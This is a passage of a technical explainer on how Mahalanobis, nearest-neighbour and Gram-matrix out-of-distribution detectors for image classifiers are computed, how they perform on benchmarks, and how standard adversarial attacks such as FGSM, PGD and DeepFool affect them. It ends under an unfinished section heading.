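# How Mahalanobis, nearest-neighbour and Gram-matrix out-of-distribution detectors fare under adversarial attack

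## Out-of-distribution scores and the attacks on them

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns every picture to one of a fixed list of classes, with no option for "none of these". A network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, will therefore assign a photograph of a house number to one of those ten, often with high confidence. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same source as the classifier's training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. OOD detectors try to catch OOD inputs before anyone relies on the label. People want these detectors for uses such as medical diagnosis and driving, where mistakes can be harmful, so it matters whether an attacker can fool them.

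Many detectors are post-hoc: they compute an OOD score from a classifier that already exists, without retraining it. The trained network that the detector reads is its backbone. An image passes through the backbone, a scoring function $S$ reduces some of the resulting numbers to a single one, and a threshold $\tau$ decides:

$$x \text{ counts as ID if } S(x) \ge \tau, \text{ and as OOD otherwise.}$$

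By the usual convention, a high score means a familiar input, so a detector that measures distance from the training data uses the negative of that distance as its score. The operator chooses the threshold $\tau$ on clean ID images, usually so that 95% of them pass.

### Features, logits and two reference scores

A backbone works in layers. Each hidden layer turns the output of the layer before it into a new list of numbers, its activations or features. The last layer produces one number per class, the logit, and the class with the largest logit is the prediction. The softmax function converts the $K$ logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$ into positive numbers that sum to one:

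$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)}}$$

Feature-space detectors score an input using the network's hidden layers. The three main kinds use the Mahalanobis distance, the distance to the nearest training examples, or Gram matrices. Logit-based scores need only the network's final outputs, and nearly all other methods are compared with two of these scores.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the maximum softmax probability, $S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_y p(y \mid x)$, as an OOD score. They found that OOD inputs tend to receive lower values than ID inputs, which is enough for a useful ranking. They did not claim that the score is a trustworthy probability, and their handwritten-digit classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 91%.

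Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, replaced it with the energy

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)/T},$$

where $T$ is a temperature, set to 1 in the comparison below. The detector uses $-E(x)$ as its score, so that high again means familiar. For $T = 1$ the two scores are close relatives:

$$\log S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = E(x) + \max_i f_i(x)$$

The softmax score depends only on the gaps between logits. Adding 5 to every logit leaves it unchanged but raises the negative energy, $-E$, by 5. Energy therefore keeps information about the overall size of the logits that softmax discards. Liu and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number with softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99 but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11. The difference matters less to an attacker, since both scores are simple functions of the logits and have a usable gradient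 almost everywhere.

### AUROC and FPR95

AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random OOD input as more out-of-distribution than a random ID input. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as ID when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs.

Suppose four ID images score 9, 8, 7 and 5, and four OOD images score 6, 4, 3 and 2. The ID image has the higher score in fifteen of the sixteen possible ID-OOD pairs (the exception is 5 against 6), so the AUROC is 15/16, about 94%. A threshold that accepts at least 95% of the ID images has to accept all four, so it is set at 5. It also accepts the OOD image that scores 6, one of four, so the FPR95 is 25%.

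If an attacker alters the OOD images until they score 12, 11, 11 and 10, the ID image loses all sixteen comparisons, so AUROC falls to 0% and FPR95 rises to 100%. An AUROC near 0% is much worse than the 50% of a coin toss, because it means the detector rates the attacked inputs as more familiar than clean ID images. Reversing the rule would not solve the problem, even though the score still separates the two groups. The reversed rule would get fifteen of the sixteen unattacked pairs wrong, and an attacker who knew about it could stop raising the scores at 8.

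FPR95 and AUROC can disagree. With a CIFAR-10 classifier and house numbers as the OOD set, Liu and colleagues found that switching from the softmax score to the energy score improved FPR95 from 48.49% to 35.59% but slightly worsened AUROC, from 91.89% to 90.96%. AUROC summarizes performance over all thresholds, but a deployed detector uses only one, so FPR95 is probably the closer guide to what an attacker would face.

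### How an attack alters an image

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually very slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the most that any pixel value may change. A common choice is 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, or eight brightness steps in an 8-bit image. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained why such small changes can be enough. If a model adds up $n$ pixel values with weights of average size $m$, an attacker who moves every pixel value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by $\epsilon m n$. This shift grows with the number of pixel values, and even a small CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of them.

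The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of the full allowed size $\epsilon$, $x' = x + \epsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$. Here $L$ is the classification loss, which training lowers, and $y$ is the true label. The sign of the gradient determines whether the attack brightens or darkens each pixel.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for it as the main test of robustness. It runs as follows:

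1. Start at the original image, or at a random point within the budget around it.
2. Pass the current image through the network, compute the loss, and work out its gradient with respect to every pixel.
3. Move every pixel by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Where a pixel has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, pull it back to that limit. This is the projection.
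5. Return to step 2, typically some tens of times. A careful attacker also restarts from other random points and keeps the best result.

In one line, with $\Pi$ for the projection:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y))\right)$$

The same procedure can be used to attack a detector as well as a classifier. The attacker replaces $L$ with $S$ and chooses whether to increase or decrease $S$.

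Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. PGD has since become the standard benchmark attack on defences, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025). FGSM underestimates the worst case, as *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) also notes. But the conjecture rests on experiments with classification losses, so it does not automatically apply to a detector's score, especially one computed using steps that have no useful gradient.

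*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) looks for the smallest change to an input that alters its label, with no fixed limit on the size of that change. It treats the boundaries between classes as flat, steps to the nearest one, recomputes, and repeats until the label flips. The search is greedy, so it may miss the smallest change.

The choice of attack algorithm makes a large difference, and FGSM alone is a mild test of a detector. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier. FGSM succeeded on 59% of images, PGD on 99.9% and DeepFool on all of them.

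### Four goals that papers often mix

"Adversarial attack on an OOD detector" can mean any of the following.

| Attacker's goal | Starting image | What the attacker optimises | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the class, ignore the detector | ID | Raise the classification loss $L$ | Wrong label, whatever the detector does |
| Change the class and evade the detector | ID | Raise $L$ and keep $S$ high, in a joint objective | Wrong label and $S \ge \tau$ |
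| Pass an OOD image as ID | OOD | Raise $S$ | $S \ge \tau$ |
| Make an ID image look OOD | ID | Lower $S$ | $S < \tau$ |

An attacker who only wants to change the class may also fool a logit-based detector by accident. PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has flipped, which tends to drive a wrong class's logit far above the rest, and the softmax and energy scores treat a dominant logit as a sign that the input is in-distribution. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Lorenz and colleagues ran PGD against the classifier alone and measured AUROCs of 4.08% for softmax and 0.12% for energy. Their test used attacked in-distribution photographs as the OOD inputs, and in nearly every pair of attacked and clean photographs, the attacked one scored as more in-distribution.

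DeepFool has the same goal, but it stops just past the decision boundary, where two classes are nearly tied, so the top probability is presumably modest. In the same experiments on CIFAR-10, the softmax score reached an AUROC of 86.85% against DeepFool and 43.62% against PGD. Testing with DeepFool alone could therefore have made the softmax score look fairly robust.

Changing the class and evading the detector together is a stricter demand. The attacker needs one loss with two terms, for instance

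$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; L(x+\delta, y) + \lambda \, S(x+\delta),$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation and $\lambda$ sets how much weight evasion gets. The terms can pull in different directions, and a poor choice of $\lambda$ can make the attack fail even where a suitable perturbation exists.

The other two goals don't involve the label. An OOD-to-ID attack makes an OOD image pass as ID, which defeats the purpose of the detector. An ID-to-OOD attack makes an ID image look OOD, which causes false alarms. These do harm wherever an alarm stops a machine or sends the case to a person. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, ran both attacks with 40 steps of PGD on the score itself, at a budget of 8/255. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the energy score's AUROC was 3.24% when they raised the scores of OOD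 images and 20.79% when they lowered the scores of ID images. With CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, the order reversed, at 5.23% and 2.11%. Neither direction is reliably easier to attack, so robustness has to be measured separately in each.

A fooling image also passes as in-distribution, but the attacker needs no starting photograph and follows no perturbation budget. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved images by mutating them and keeping those the classifier scored highest. The results looked like static or abstract patterns to people. Within 50 generations, a digit classifier assigned such images to digit classes with at least 99.99% confidence. ImageNet was harder. Images evolved pixel by pixel reached a median confidence of about 22% after 20,000 generations, although a method that favours regular patterns reached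 88% after 5,000. A budget is meant to keep an altered image recognisable as what it was, so an attacker has no reason to respect one when nobody inspects the input.

### What the attacker knows and what the attacker aims at

A white-box attacker knows the network's architecture and weights and the details of the defence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) use the term this way in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, withholding only the outcome of any randomness at test time. A black-box attacker can submit inputs and observe the outputs, or build adversarial images on a different model and hope they transfer.

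An attacker's access to the model does not determine what the attack targets. An oblivious attack targets the classifier and ignores the detector, while an adaptive attack targets the detector, sometimes by replacing steps that have no useful gradient with smooth approximations (a method called BPDA). An attacker who has every weight of the backbone can still run plain PGD on the classification loss. That attack is white-box towards the classifier but oblivious to the detector, so calling it simply "white-box" overstates its strength.

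Adapting an attack to a detector does not guarantee that the attack is strong. Stoica and colleagues built a detector, ROSS, that combines the median and the spread of a base score over noisy copies of the input. Their main tests ran PGD on the base score. When they attacked ROSS itself, averaging gradients over the noise, it scored about three AUROC points higher than under the simpler attack. Researchers who report that a detector survived an adaptive attack therefore have to show that the optimisation worked. Athalye and colleagues list signs that it did not, such as an attack that still fails on some inputs when the perturbation size is unlimited. They also note that a defender has to argue that no working attack exists, because a single one is enough to break the defence.

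Most disagreement about feature-space detectors starts with which of these attacks each study used. Lorenz and colleagues tested sixteen post-hoc detectors and reported partial success only for the two based on Mahalanobis distance. They state that they attacked the classifier, and they leave adaptive attacks to the last level of a proposed four-level roadmap. Their result therefore applies to an attacker who does not know about the detector, whereas one who does can include the Mahalanobis distance in the attack's loss.

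## How the Mahalanobis, nearest-neighbour and Gram-matrix scores are computed

To include a detector's score in a loss, an attacker has to know how the detector computes it. For all three feature-space detectors, the operator first runs the training images through the backbone once and records information about their features. The detector then scores each new image by how far its features deviate from that record. The Mahalanobis detector stores class averages and spreads, the nearest-neighbour detector stores the training features themselves, and the Gram detector stores the usual range of correlations within each layer.

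### Mahalanobis distance

Some hidden features vary much more than others. A difference of 0.3 is small for a feature that normally varies by 2 but large for one that barely varies, and Euclidean distance treats both the same. The Mahalanobis distance measures the difference in each direction relative to the normal spread in that direction.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, built an OOD score from it. Write $f(x)$ for the output of the penultimate layer, the last hidden layer before the logits. From $N$ training images, $N_c$ of them in class $c$, the method computes one mean per class and a single covariance matrix for all classes together:

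$$\hat\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} f(x_i), \qquad \hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} \big(f(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\big)\big(f(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\big)^\top$$

The covariance matrix records how much each feature varies around its class mean and how strongly pairs of features vary together. There is a practical reason for sharing it. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, and the network that Lee and colleagues used has 512 features, so a separate matrix for each class would have no inverse, and the score needs the inverse:

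$$M(x) = \max_c \; -\big(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\big)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} \big(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\big)$$

This is the negative of the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean.

Take two uncorrelated features with variances 4 and 0.01, and an input that differs from the nearest class mean by (2, 0.3). The squared distance is

$$\frac{2^2}{4} + \frac{0.3^2}{0.01} = 1 + 9 = 10,$$

so the score is −10. In squared Euclidean distance the same input is 4 + 0.09 = 4.09 away, and the second feature supplies about 2% of the total. Here it supplies 90%. If the features are correlated, the same sum applies along the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, which are the directions in which the features vary without correlation. An attacker who wants to bring the distance down would therefore pay most attention to directions in which the training features barely move.

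Lee and colleagues justified the score by appealing to Gaussians, the bell-shaped distributions that a mean and a covariance describe completely. If the features of each class follow a Gaussian and all classes share one covariance, the class probabilities have exactly the softmax form. They inferred that the features of a softmax classifier might follow such Gaussians. This is not a proof, because features that are not Gaussian can also give softmax probabilities. They also found that assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean, in Mahalanobis distance, was about as accurate as using the softmax classifier. But Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, later tested the features of each class for normality and rejected it at the 5% level. The score can still rank images usefully, though it is hard to defend as a measure of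 probability density.

### Input pre-processing and the sum over layers

The full method has two further parts, and both change the results a lot. Before scoring a test image, the detector alters it:

$$\hat{x} = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x M(x)\big)$$

This is the FGSM step with the detector's score in place of the classification loss. Here $\varepsilon$ is a setting of the detector, not an attacker's budget. The step raises the score of every image, so it helps only if it raises the scores of ID images more than those of OOD images. To take this step, the detector must compute the gradient an attacker would want, even in normal use.

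The second addition is to score several layers. Lee and colleagues read the output at the end of every block of the network. A layer in an image classifier consists of channels, each a grid of activations that covers the image, and the method averages each grid to a single number. Every layer $\ell$ gets its own class means, its own covariance and its own altered copy of the test image. The final score is a weighted sum,

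$$\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell M_\ell(x),$$

where a logistic regression sets the weights $\alpha_\ell$ by learning to separate ID images from a set of negative examples. A layer that doesn't help should end up with a weight near zero.

The paper's main breakdown used a 34-layer ResNet, a common type of image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset as OOD images. The softmax score had an FPR95 of 67.5%, and the plain Mahalanobis score reduced it to 45.5%. Adding only pre-processing to the Mahalanobis score reduced it to 7.7%, adding only the sum over layers reduced it to 8.6%, and adding both reduced it to 3.6%. The two additions therefore accounted for most of the improvement over softmax.

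Lee and colleagues obtained these figures by tuning the weights and $\varepsilon$ on a validation set that included 1,000 images from the same OOD dataset they then tested on, which an operator would rarely have. When they tuned on FGSM images instead of OOD ones, the FPR95 in the same experiment rose from 3.6% to 24.2%. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, it rose from 8.1% to 58.1%. With some other OOD datasets, performance fell only slightly, so the effect of not knowing the OOD data in advance seems to vary a great deal.

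### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Plain Mahalanobis distance detects OOD images well when they look nothing like the training data (far-OOD) and poorly when they look similar (near-OOD). In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) examined why, using a CIFAR-100 classifier with CIFAR-10 images as the OOD set. They split the distance into contributions from each eigenvector of the covariance matrix. OOD images lay further out than ID images along the 120 directions with the largest variance. Along the remaining directions the two sets looked the same, but there were so many of these directions that their combined contribution to the distance outweighed that of the 120 useful ones.

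Their remedy is to fit one more Gaussian, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, to all the training features without regard to class, and subtract the distance to it. With $\text{MD}_k$ for the squared distance to class $k$ and $\text{MD}_0$ for the squared distance to this background Gaussian,

$$\text{RMD}_k(x) = \text{MD}_k(x) - \text{MD}_0(x), \qquad S(x) = -\min_k \text{RMD}_k(x).$$

In the example above, suppose the second feature has the same mean and the same variance of 0.01 in every class. It then contributes 9 to both the class distance and the background distance, and cancels when the second is subtracted from the first. Suppose also that the first feature, which distinguishes the classes, varies more across the whole dataset than within a class, with a variance of 16, and that the input lies 2 away from its overall mean. The background distance is 4/16 + 9 = 9.25, so the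 relative distance is 10 − 9.25 = 0.75, which depends only on the first feature.

The subtraction would be a mistake if the second feature's unusual value were the main thing distinguishing an OOD image from ID ones, but this doesn't seem to have mattered much in the experiments. AUROC rose from about 75% to about 81% for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, from 88.5% to 89.7% with the two datasets swapped, and from 53.1% to 69.0% on a benchmark of bacterial DNA sequences. Ren and colleagues also simulated data in which ID and OOD inputs differed along only one direction, and AUROC rose from 83% to 100%.

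The advantage mostly disappears for a large network trained first on a big general dataset and then on the task. A vision transformer (a newer type of image network) trained this way reached 94.4% with the plain distance and 93.1% with the relative one on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. Ren and colleagues conjecture that the extra training removes most of the uninformative features, which would leave little to subtract.

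### Nearest neighbours

Sun and colleagues dropped the Gaussians altogether. Their detector keeps the penultimate features of the training images and measures how far a new image lies from the $k$-th closest of them:

1. Divide each training feature vector by its length, $z_i = f(x_i)/\|f(x_i)\|_2$, and store the result.
2. Do the same to the feature vector of the test image, which gives $z^*$.
3. Compute the Euclidean distance from $z^*$ to every stored vector and sort the distances from smallest to largest.
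4. Take the $k$-th distance, $r_k(z^*)$. The score is $S(x) = -r_k(z^*)$.

*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes setting the threshold by computing the $k$-th neighbour distance for each of $n$ reference images, sorting these distances from smallest to largest, and taking the one at position $0.95n$. Networks tend to group the images they trained on more tightly than new ones, so a threshold set on held-out images is probably safer.

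Suppose the stored features are (10, 0), (8, 6) and (0, 5), and the test feature is (3, 4). Dividing each feature by its length gives (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1) for the stored features and (0.6, 0.8) for the test feature. The distances from the test feature to the stored ones are then 0.89, 0.28 and 0.63. With $k = 2$, the detector uses the second smallest distance, 0.63, so the score is −0.63. If the limit on the distance is 0.5, the detector rejects the image.

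Normalisation can change which stored feature is nearest. Without it, the distances in this example would be 8.06, 5.39 and 3.16, and the nearest feature would be (0, 5) instead of (8, 6). For vectors of length one, the squared distance is $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them, so the score depends only on direction. ID images tend to have longer feature vectors than OOD images, and two long vectors can be far apart even when they point almost the same way. Raw distances can therefore make ID images look more isolated than OOD ones. In a test on ImageNet, Sun and colleagues found that normalisation lowered FPR95 by 61 points to 38.5%, which implies that the raw version accepted nearly every OOD image.

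The number $k$ sets how many training images must lie near an image for it to count as in-distribution. With $k = 1$, a single odd training image is enough to make the images around it count as in-distribution. If $k$ exceeds the number of images in a class, the $k$-th neighbour has to come from another class. Sun and colleagues tried ten values from 1 to 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. Averaging the distances to the $k$ nearest neighbours worked about as well as using the $k$-th distance alone.

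The nearest-neighbour detector can store far fewer features with little change in its error rate, provided $k$ shrinks in proportion. On ImageNet, a random 1% of the training features with $k = 10$ gave an FPR95 of 54.3%, against 54.7% for the full set with $k = 1{,}000$. Random sampling leaves the proportion of features near any given point roughly the same, so the tenth neighbour in the small set is about as far away as the thousandth in the full set. Using a smaller set saves considerable storage, because the full set is about 1.2 million vectors of 2,048 numbers each, or some 2.5 billion numbers. The Mahalanobis detector needs only about 6 million numbers for the same network, counting its class means and covariance matrix.

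Reports conflict on the speed of nearest-neighbour scoring. Sun and colleagues measured 10.3 milliseconds per ImageNet image with the full training set, against 7.0 for the softmax score and 35.8 for Mahalanobis. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of about forty detection methods, lists nearest neighbours among the methods that can slow inference by orders of magnitude. The search software may explain the difference, since Sun and colleagues used a library built for fast nearest-neighbour search.

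On the same CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, Sun and colleagues report an average FPR95 over five OOD datasets of 29.2% for nearest neighbours and 37.9% for Mahalanobis. Mahalanobis was clearly better on house numbers (9.2% against 28.0%) but much worse on photographs of places (83.5% against 47.8%). On ImageNet the gap was wider, with 54.7% for nearest neighbours and 87.4% for Mahalanobis. The energy score had a slightly worse FPR95 than nearest neighbours there (58.4%) but a better AUROC (86.2% against 84.4%).

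The 38.5% quoted earlier comes from a network with supervised contrastive training, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space. Because the backbone has to be trained this way to reach that figure, the figure is weak evidence of how well the score works as a post-hoc detector on an ordinary classifier.

The distance to the $k$-th neighbour can be used to estimate density, because neighbours are closer where training features are plentiful. Sun and colleagues also show theoretically that thresholding this distance matches an estimated optimal rule if OOD features are spread evenly over the regions where ID features are rare. An attacker chooses where the features land, so this result does not guarantee anything about attacked inputs.

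### Gram matrices

Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores, in their basic forms, look at one summary of the image near the end of the network. The Gram score looks at how channels behave together throughout it. Suppose a layer has $n$ channels, each with $m$ positions, and write its activations as a matrix $F$ with one row per channel. The Gram matrix is

$$G = F F^\top.$$

The Gram matrix entry for channels $i$ and $j$ is the sum, over all positions, of the product of their activations. It is large when both channels are strongly active in the same places, regardless of where those places are in the image. Gram matrices are therefore commonly used to describe texture and style.

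Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, turned this into an OOD score. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with Gram Matrices* (2020) is the conference version. They extended the matrix to higher orders by raising every activation to a power $p$ first and taking the $p$-th root of every entry afterwards:

$$G^p = \left(F^p (F^p)^\top\right)^{1/p}$$

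The powers and roots apply to each entry separately. Take two channels with activations (1, 2, 3) and (2, 2, 1). The products at the three positions are 2, 4 and 3, so the ordinary entry is their sum, 9. With $p = 2$ the entry is $\sqrt{4 + 16 + 9} \approx 5.4$, and with $p = 10$ it is about 4.02. As $p$ grows, the entry approaches the largest product, 4. Low powers therefore reflect the whole image, while high powers reflect the position where the two channels respond most strongly together.

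Sastry and Oore use every power from 1 to 10. The detector then works as follows:

1. For each class, take the training images that the classifier assigns to it. Record the smallest and largest value of every entry, at every layer and every power.
2. For a test image, find the predicted class and look up the ranges for that class.
3. Give each entry a deviation. It is 0 inside the range, $(\min - v)/|\min|$ for a value $v$ below it, and $(v - \max)/|\max|$ for a value above it.
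4. Add up the deviations within each layer $\ell$ to get $\delta_\ell(x)$.
5. Divide by the average deviation of held-out ID images at that layer, and add up the layers:

$$\Delta(x) = \sum_\ell \frac{\delta_\ell(x)}{\mathbb{E}[\delta_\ell]}$$

The score is $S(x) = -\Delta(x)$.

Suppose two entries in a layer each have a recorded range of 2 to 5. A test value of 6.5 in the first gives a deviation of (6.5 − 5)/5 = 0.3, and a value of 1 in the second gives (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. Any value from 2 to 5 gives 0. If the layer has no other deviations, its sum is 0.8. This is divided by the layer's average deviation on held-out ID images, so if that average is 0.4, the layer adds 0.8/0.4 = 2 to the total. Another layer with a raw deviation of 3 and an average of 6 adds only 0.5. Without the division, the second layer would count for more than the first, with 3 against 0.8.

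A small change to a value inside its range does not affect this score, so an attacker gets a gradient of zero there. The ranges depend on the predicted class, so an attack that changes the prediction also changes which ranges the detector applies to the image.

The Gram matrix of a layer with $n$ channels has $n(n+1)/2$ different entries. With 512 channels, that is 131,328 entries for each of ten powers. To save time and storage, Sastry and Oore replaced the entries with the sum of each row, which leaves 512 values per power. All their reported results use row sums, which they say changed the results by less than 0.5%. When they tested each part of the network separately, earlier layers separated ID from OOD images better than later ones. High powers did better than low ones, with little further gain beyond the fourth power.

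The Gram-matrix method needs no OOD images for tuning, which is an advantage over the multi-layer Mahalanobis score. Sastry and Oore compared the two, along with softmax and another output-based score, on 24 combinations of network, training data and OOD data. They judged their own method best in 15, tied in 6 and second in 3. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with images of house numbers as the OOD data, the Gram-matrix method had an AUROC of 99.5%, compared with 99.1% for Mahalanobis. They also state that their method does not perform well on near-OOD images, such as CIFAR-100 images shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier.

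### Gram scores in open-source code

*Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.gram*, from the OOD detector library pytorch-ood, includes the formulas above, but the code computes the score differently. It groups the training images by true label instead of predicted class, and it takes the root after summing a row instead of before. It also doesn't divide by each layer's average deviation. Instead, it divides the final total by 50, and dividing by a constant doesn't change how the images rank.

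The code differs most from the published method in how it uses the ranges. It stores a single minimum and maximum for each class, layer and power across all channels. At test time it adds up the values of all channels and compares the sum with this range, which was computed from individual values. Suppose a layer has three channels, the stored range is 2 to 5, and an image produces the values 3, 4 and 5. Every value is inside the range, so the published method finds no deviation. The code compares their sum, 12, with 5 and reports a deviation of 1.4. Real layers have dozens or hundreds of channels, so the sum will usually be far above the range. The resulting score probably reflects overall activity more than unusual correlations, and the flat region inside the range, where the deviation is zero, almost disappears.

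According to the file, parts of it come from OpenOOD, the code behind the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues. If OpenOOD handles the ranges in the same way, its Gram-matrix results are for a different score from the one Sastry and Oore proposed.

The original formulas have practical problems too. According to the documentation of scio, another open-source implementation, the tenth power can exceed the largest number the computer can represent. The code then ignores the affected entries, so an image in which every entry overflows gets a total deviation of zero, which marks it as maximally familiar. The documentation also warns that a few extreme training images can stretch the ranges until no held-out image falls outside them. The average deviation is then zero, and the formula divides by it. Replacing the minimum and maximum with quantiles, which leave out the most extreme training values,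 eases the second problem and may ease the first. Two studies that report attacking "the Gram detector" may therefore have attacked rather different functions.

### Clean performance on a common benchmark

The original papers used different networks, OOD datasets and tuning rules, so their figures are hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues tested all of these scores under one protocol. They trained an 18-layer ResNet three times on each CIFAR dataset and used a standard 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. They sorted the OOD datasets into a near group and a far group. For CIFAR-10, the near group contains CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and the far group contains images of handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and places.

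The Mahalanobis and Gram scores perform much worse than originally reported. The single-layer Mahalanobis score does slightly worse than softmax on CIFAR-10, but its AUROC is only 55.4% on near-OOD images for ImageNet. The multi-layer version is worse than the single-layer one in every comparison, and its AUROC is below 50% on near-OOD images for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The Gram score has an AUROC of only 71.7% on far-OOD images for CIFAR-10.

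The results probably differ for several reasons. The earlier papers relied heavily on resized versions of Tiny ImageNet and of LSUN, a collection of scene photographs. Zhang and colleagues exclude these because the resizing left visible artefacts that make detection trivial. They also tune every method on OOD images whose categories don't appear in the test, whereas the multi-layer Mahalanobis score had depended on tuning with the test's own OOD dataset. This difference in tuning seems the best explanation for why adding layers helped in 2018 and hurt in 2023. For Gram matrices, the code may also be a cause, because both evaluations include images of house numbers, which don't have the resizing problem.

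Relative Mahalanobis and nearest neighbours do better than the plain Mahalanobis distance. Relative Mahalanobis beats the plain distance on both groups in all four of the benchmarks Zhang and colleagues ran, and they note that the relative score works much better with transformers than with ResNets. Nearest neighbours give the best results of these scores on CIFAR-10, but fall below softmax on near-OOD images for ImageNet. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) again found that the plain distance performed poorly on OpenOOD's near-OOD images, and proposed adjusting the covariance for each input.

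Changes that leave the subject of a photograph intact can make these detectors less accurate, even without an attacker. When Zhang and colleagues added blurred, restyled and newly collected photographs of the known classes to the in-distribution images for ImageNet, the near-OOD AUROC of most methods fell by more than ten points.

A detector with a clean AUROC near 50% performs at about chance level, so a small drop under attack doesn't show that it is robust. All performance figures in the table below are AUROCs in percent. The first-published figures are for a CIFAR-10 classifier with images of house numbers as the OOD set, except for relative Mahalanobis, which uses CIFAR-100.

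| Score | What it reads | What it stores | Layers | First published | Zhang and colleagues, CIFAR-10, near / far | Zhang and colleagues, ImageNet, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, single layer | Penultimate features | Class means, one shared covariance | 1 | 93.9 | 84.2 / 89.7 | 55.4 / 74.3 |
| Mahalanobis, weighted sum | Channel averages at the end of each block | Means and covariance per layer, layer weights | Several | 99.1 (with pre-processing) | 60.4 / 73.9 | 49.7 / 67.5 |
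| Relative Mahalanobis | Penultimate features | As single layer, plus one overall mean and covariance | 1 | 89.7 | 89.8 / 92.2 | 77.0 / 86.4 |
| Nearest neighbours | Penultimate features, scaled to length one | All training features, or a sample of them | 1 | 95.5 | 90.6 / 93.0 | 71.1 / 90.2 |
| Gram matrices | Channel correlations and the predicted class | Minimum and maximum per class, layer, power and entry; average deviation per layer | All | 99.5 | 58.7 / 71.7 | 61.7 / 79.7 |
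| Softmax, for comparison | Logits | Nothing | Output only | – | 88.0 / 90.7 | 76.0 / 85.2 |

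## The case that feature-space detectors are harder to fool

The case that the Mahalanobis distance resists attack doesn't depend on how well it detects clean OOD images. It has three premises:

1. A classifier's outputs discard much of the information in its features.
2. An attack that changes the class also moves the features in directions that the classifier hardly uses.
3. Dividing by the covariance magnifies movement in those directions, so the attacked image ends up far from the training data.

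If all three hold, an attacker can make the classifier give a confident wrong label and the detector can still flag the input. This argument doesn't depend on two others, that a neighbour search has no gradient to follow and that several layers are harder to fool than one, so it would apply even to a single-layer detector with usable gradients.

### Information that the outputs discard

The last layer computes the logits from the penultimate features $f(x)$ as $Wf(x) + b$, where $W$ has one row of weights per class and $b$ is a list of constants. With ten classes and 512 features, $W$ has ten rows, so at least 502 independent directions in feature space have no effect on any logit. Moving an input's features any distance along these directions leaves its softmax and energy scores unchanged. A 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet has 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, which leaves at least 1,048 such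 directions.

Lee and colleagues had a related reason for preferring features. They called the output space "label-overfitted", because softmax confidence can be high for abnormal inputs that lie far from the boundary between classes. For example, a classifier might tell cats from dogs using two features, where the cat logit exceeds the dog logit by four times the first feature and the second feature has no weight. Cats cluster around (1, 0), with a variance of 0.04 in each feature. A typical cat gets a softmax score of 98.2%. So does an input at (1, 3), although its squared Mahalanobis distance from the cats is 9/0.04 = 225. An input at (5, 3) has a squared distance of 625, but its softmax score is almost 100%.

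The first premise therefore holds, at least for the last layer, but it concerns only what information is available. A detector still has to use that information, and an attacker with the network's weights can compute the same features.

### Traces in directions the classifier hardly uses

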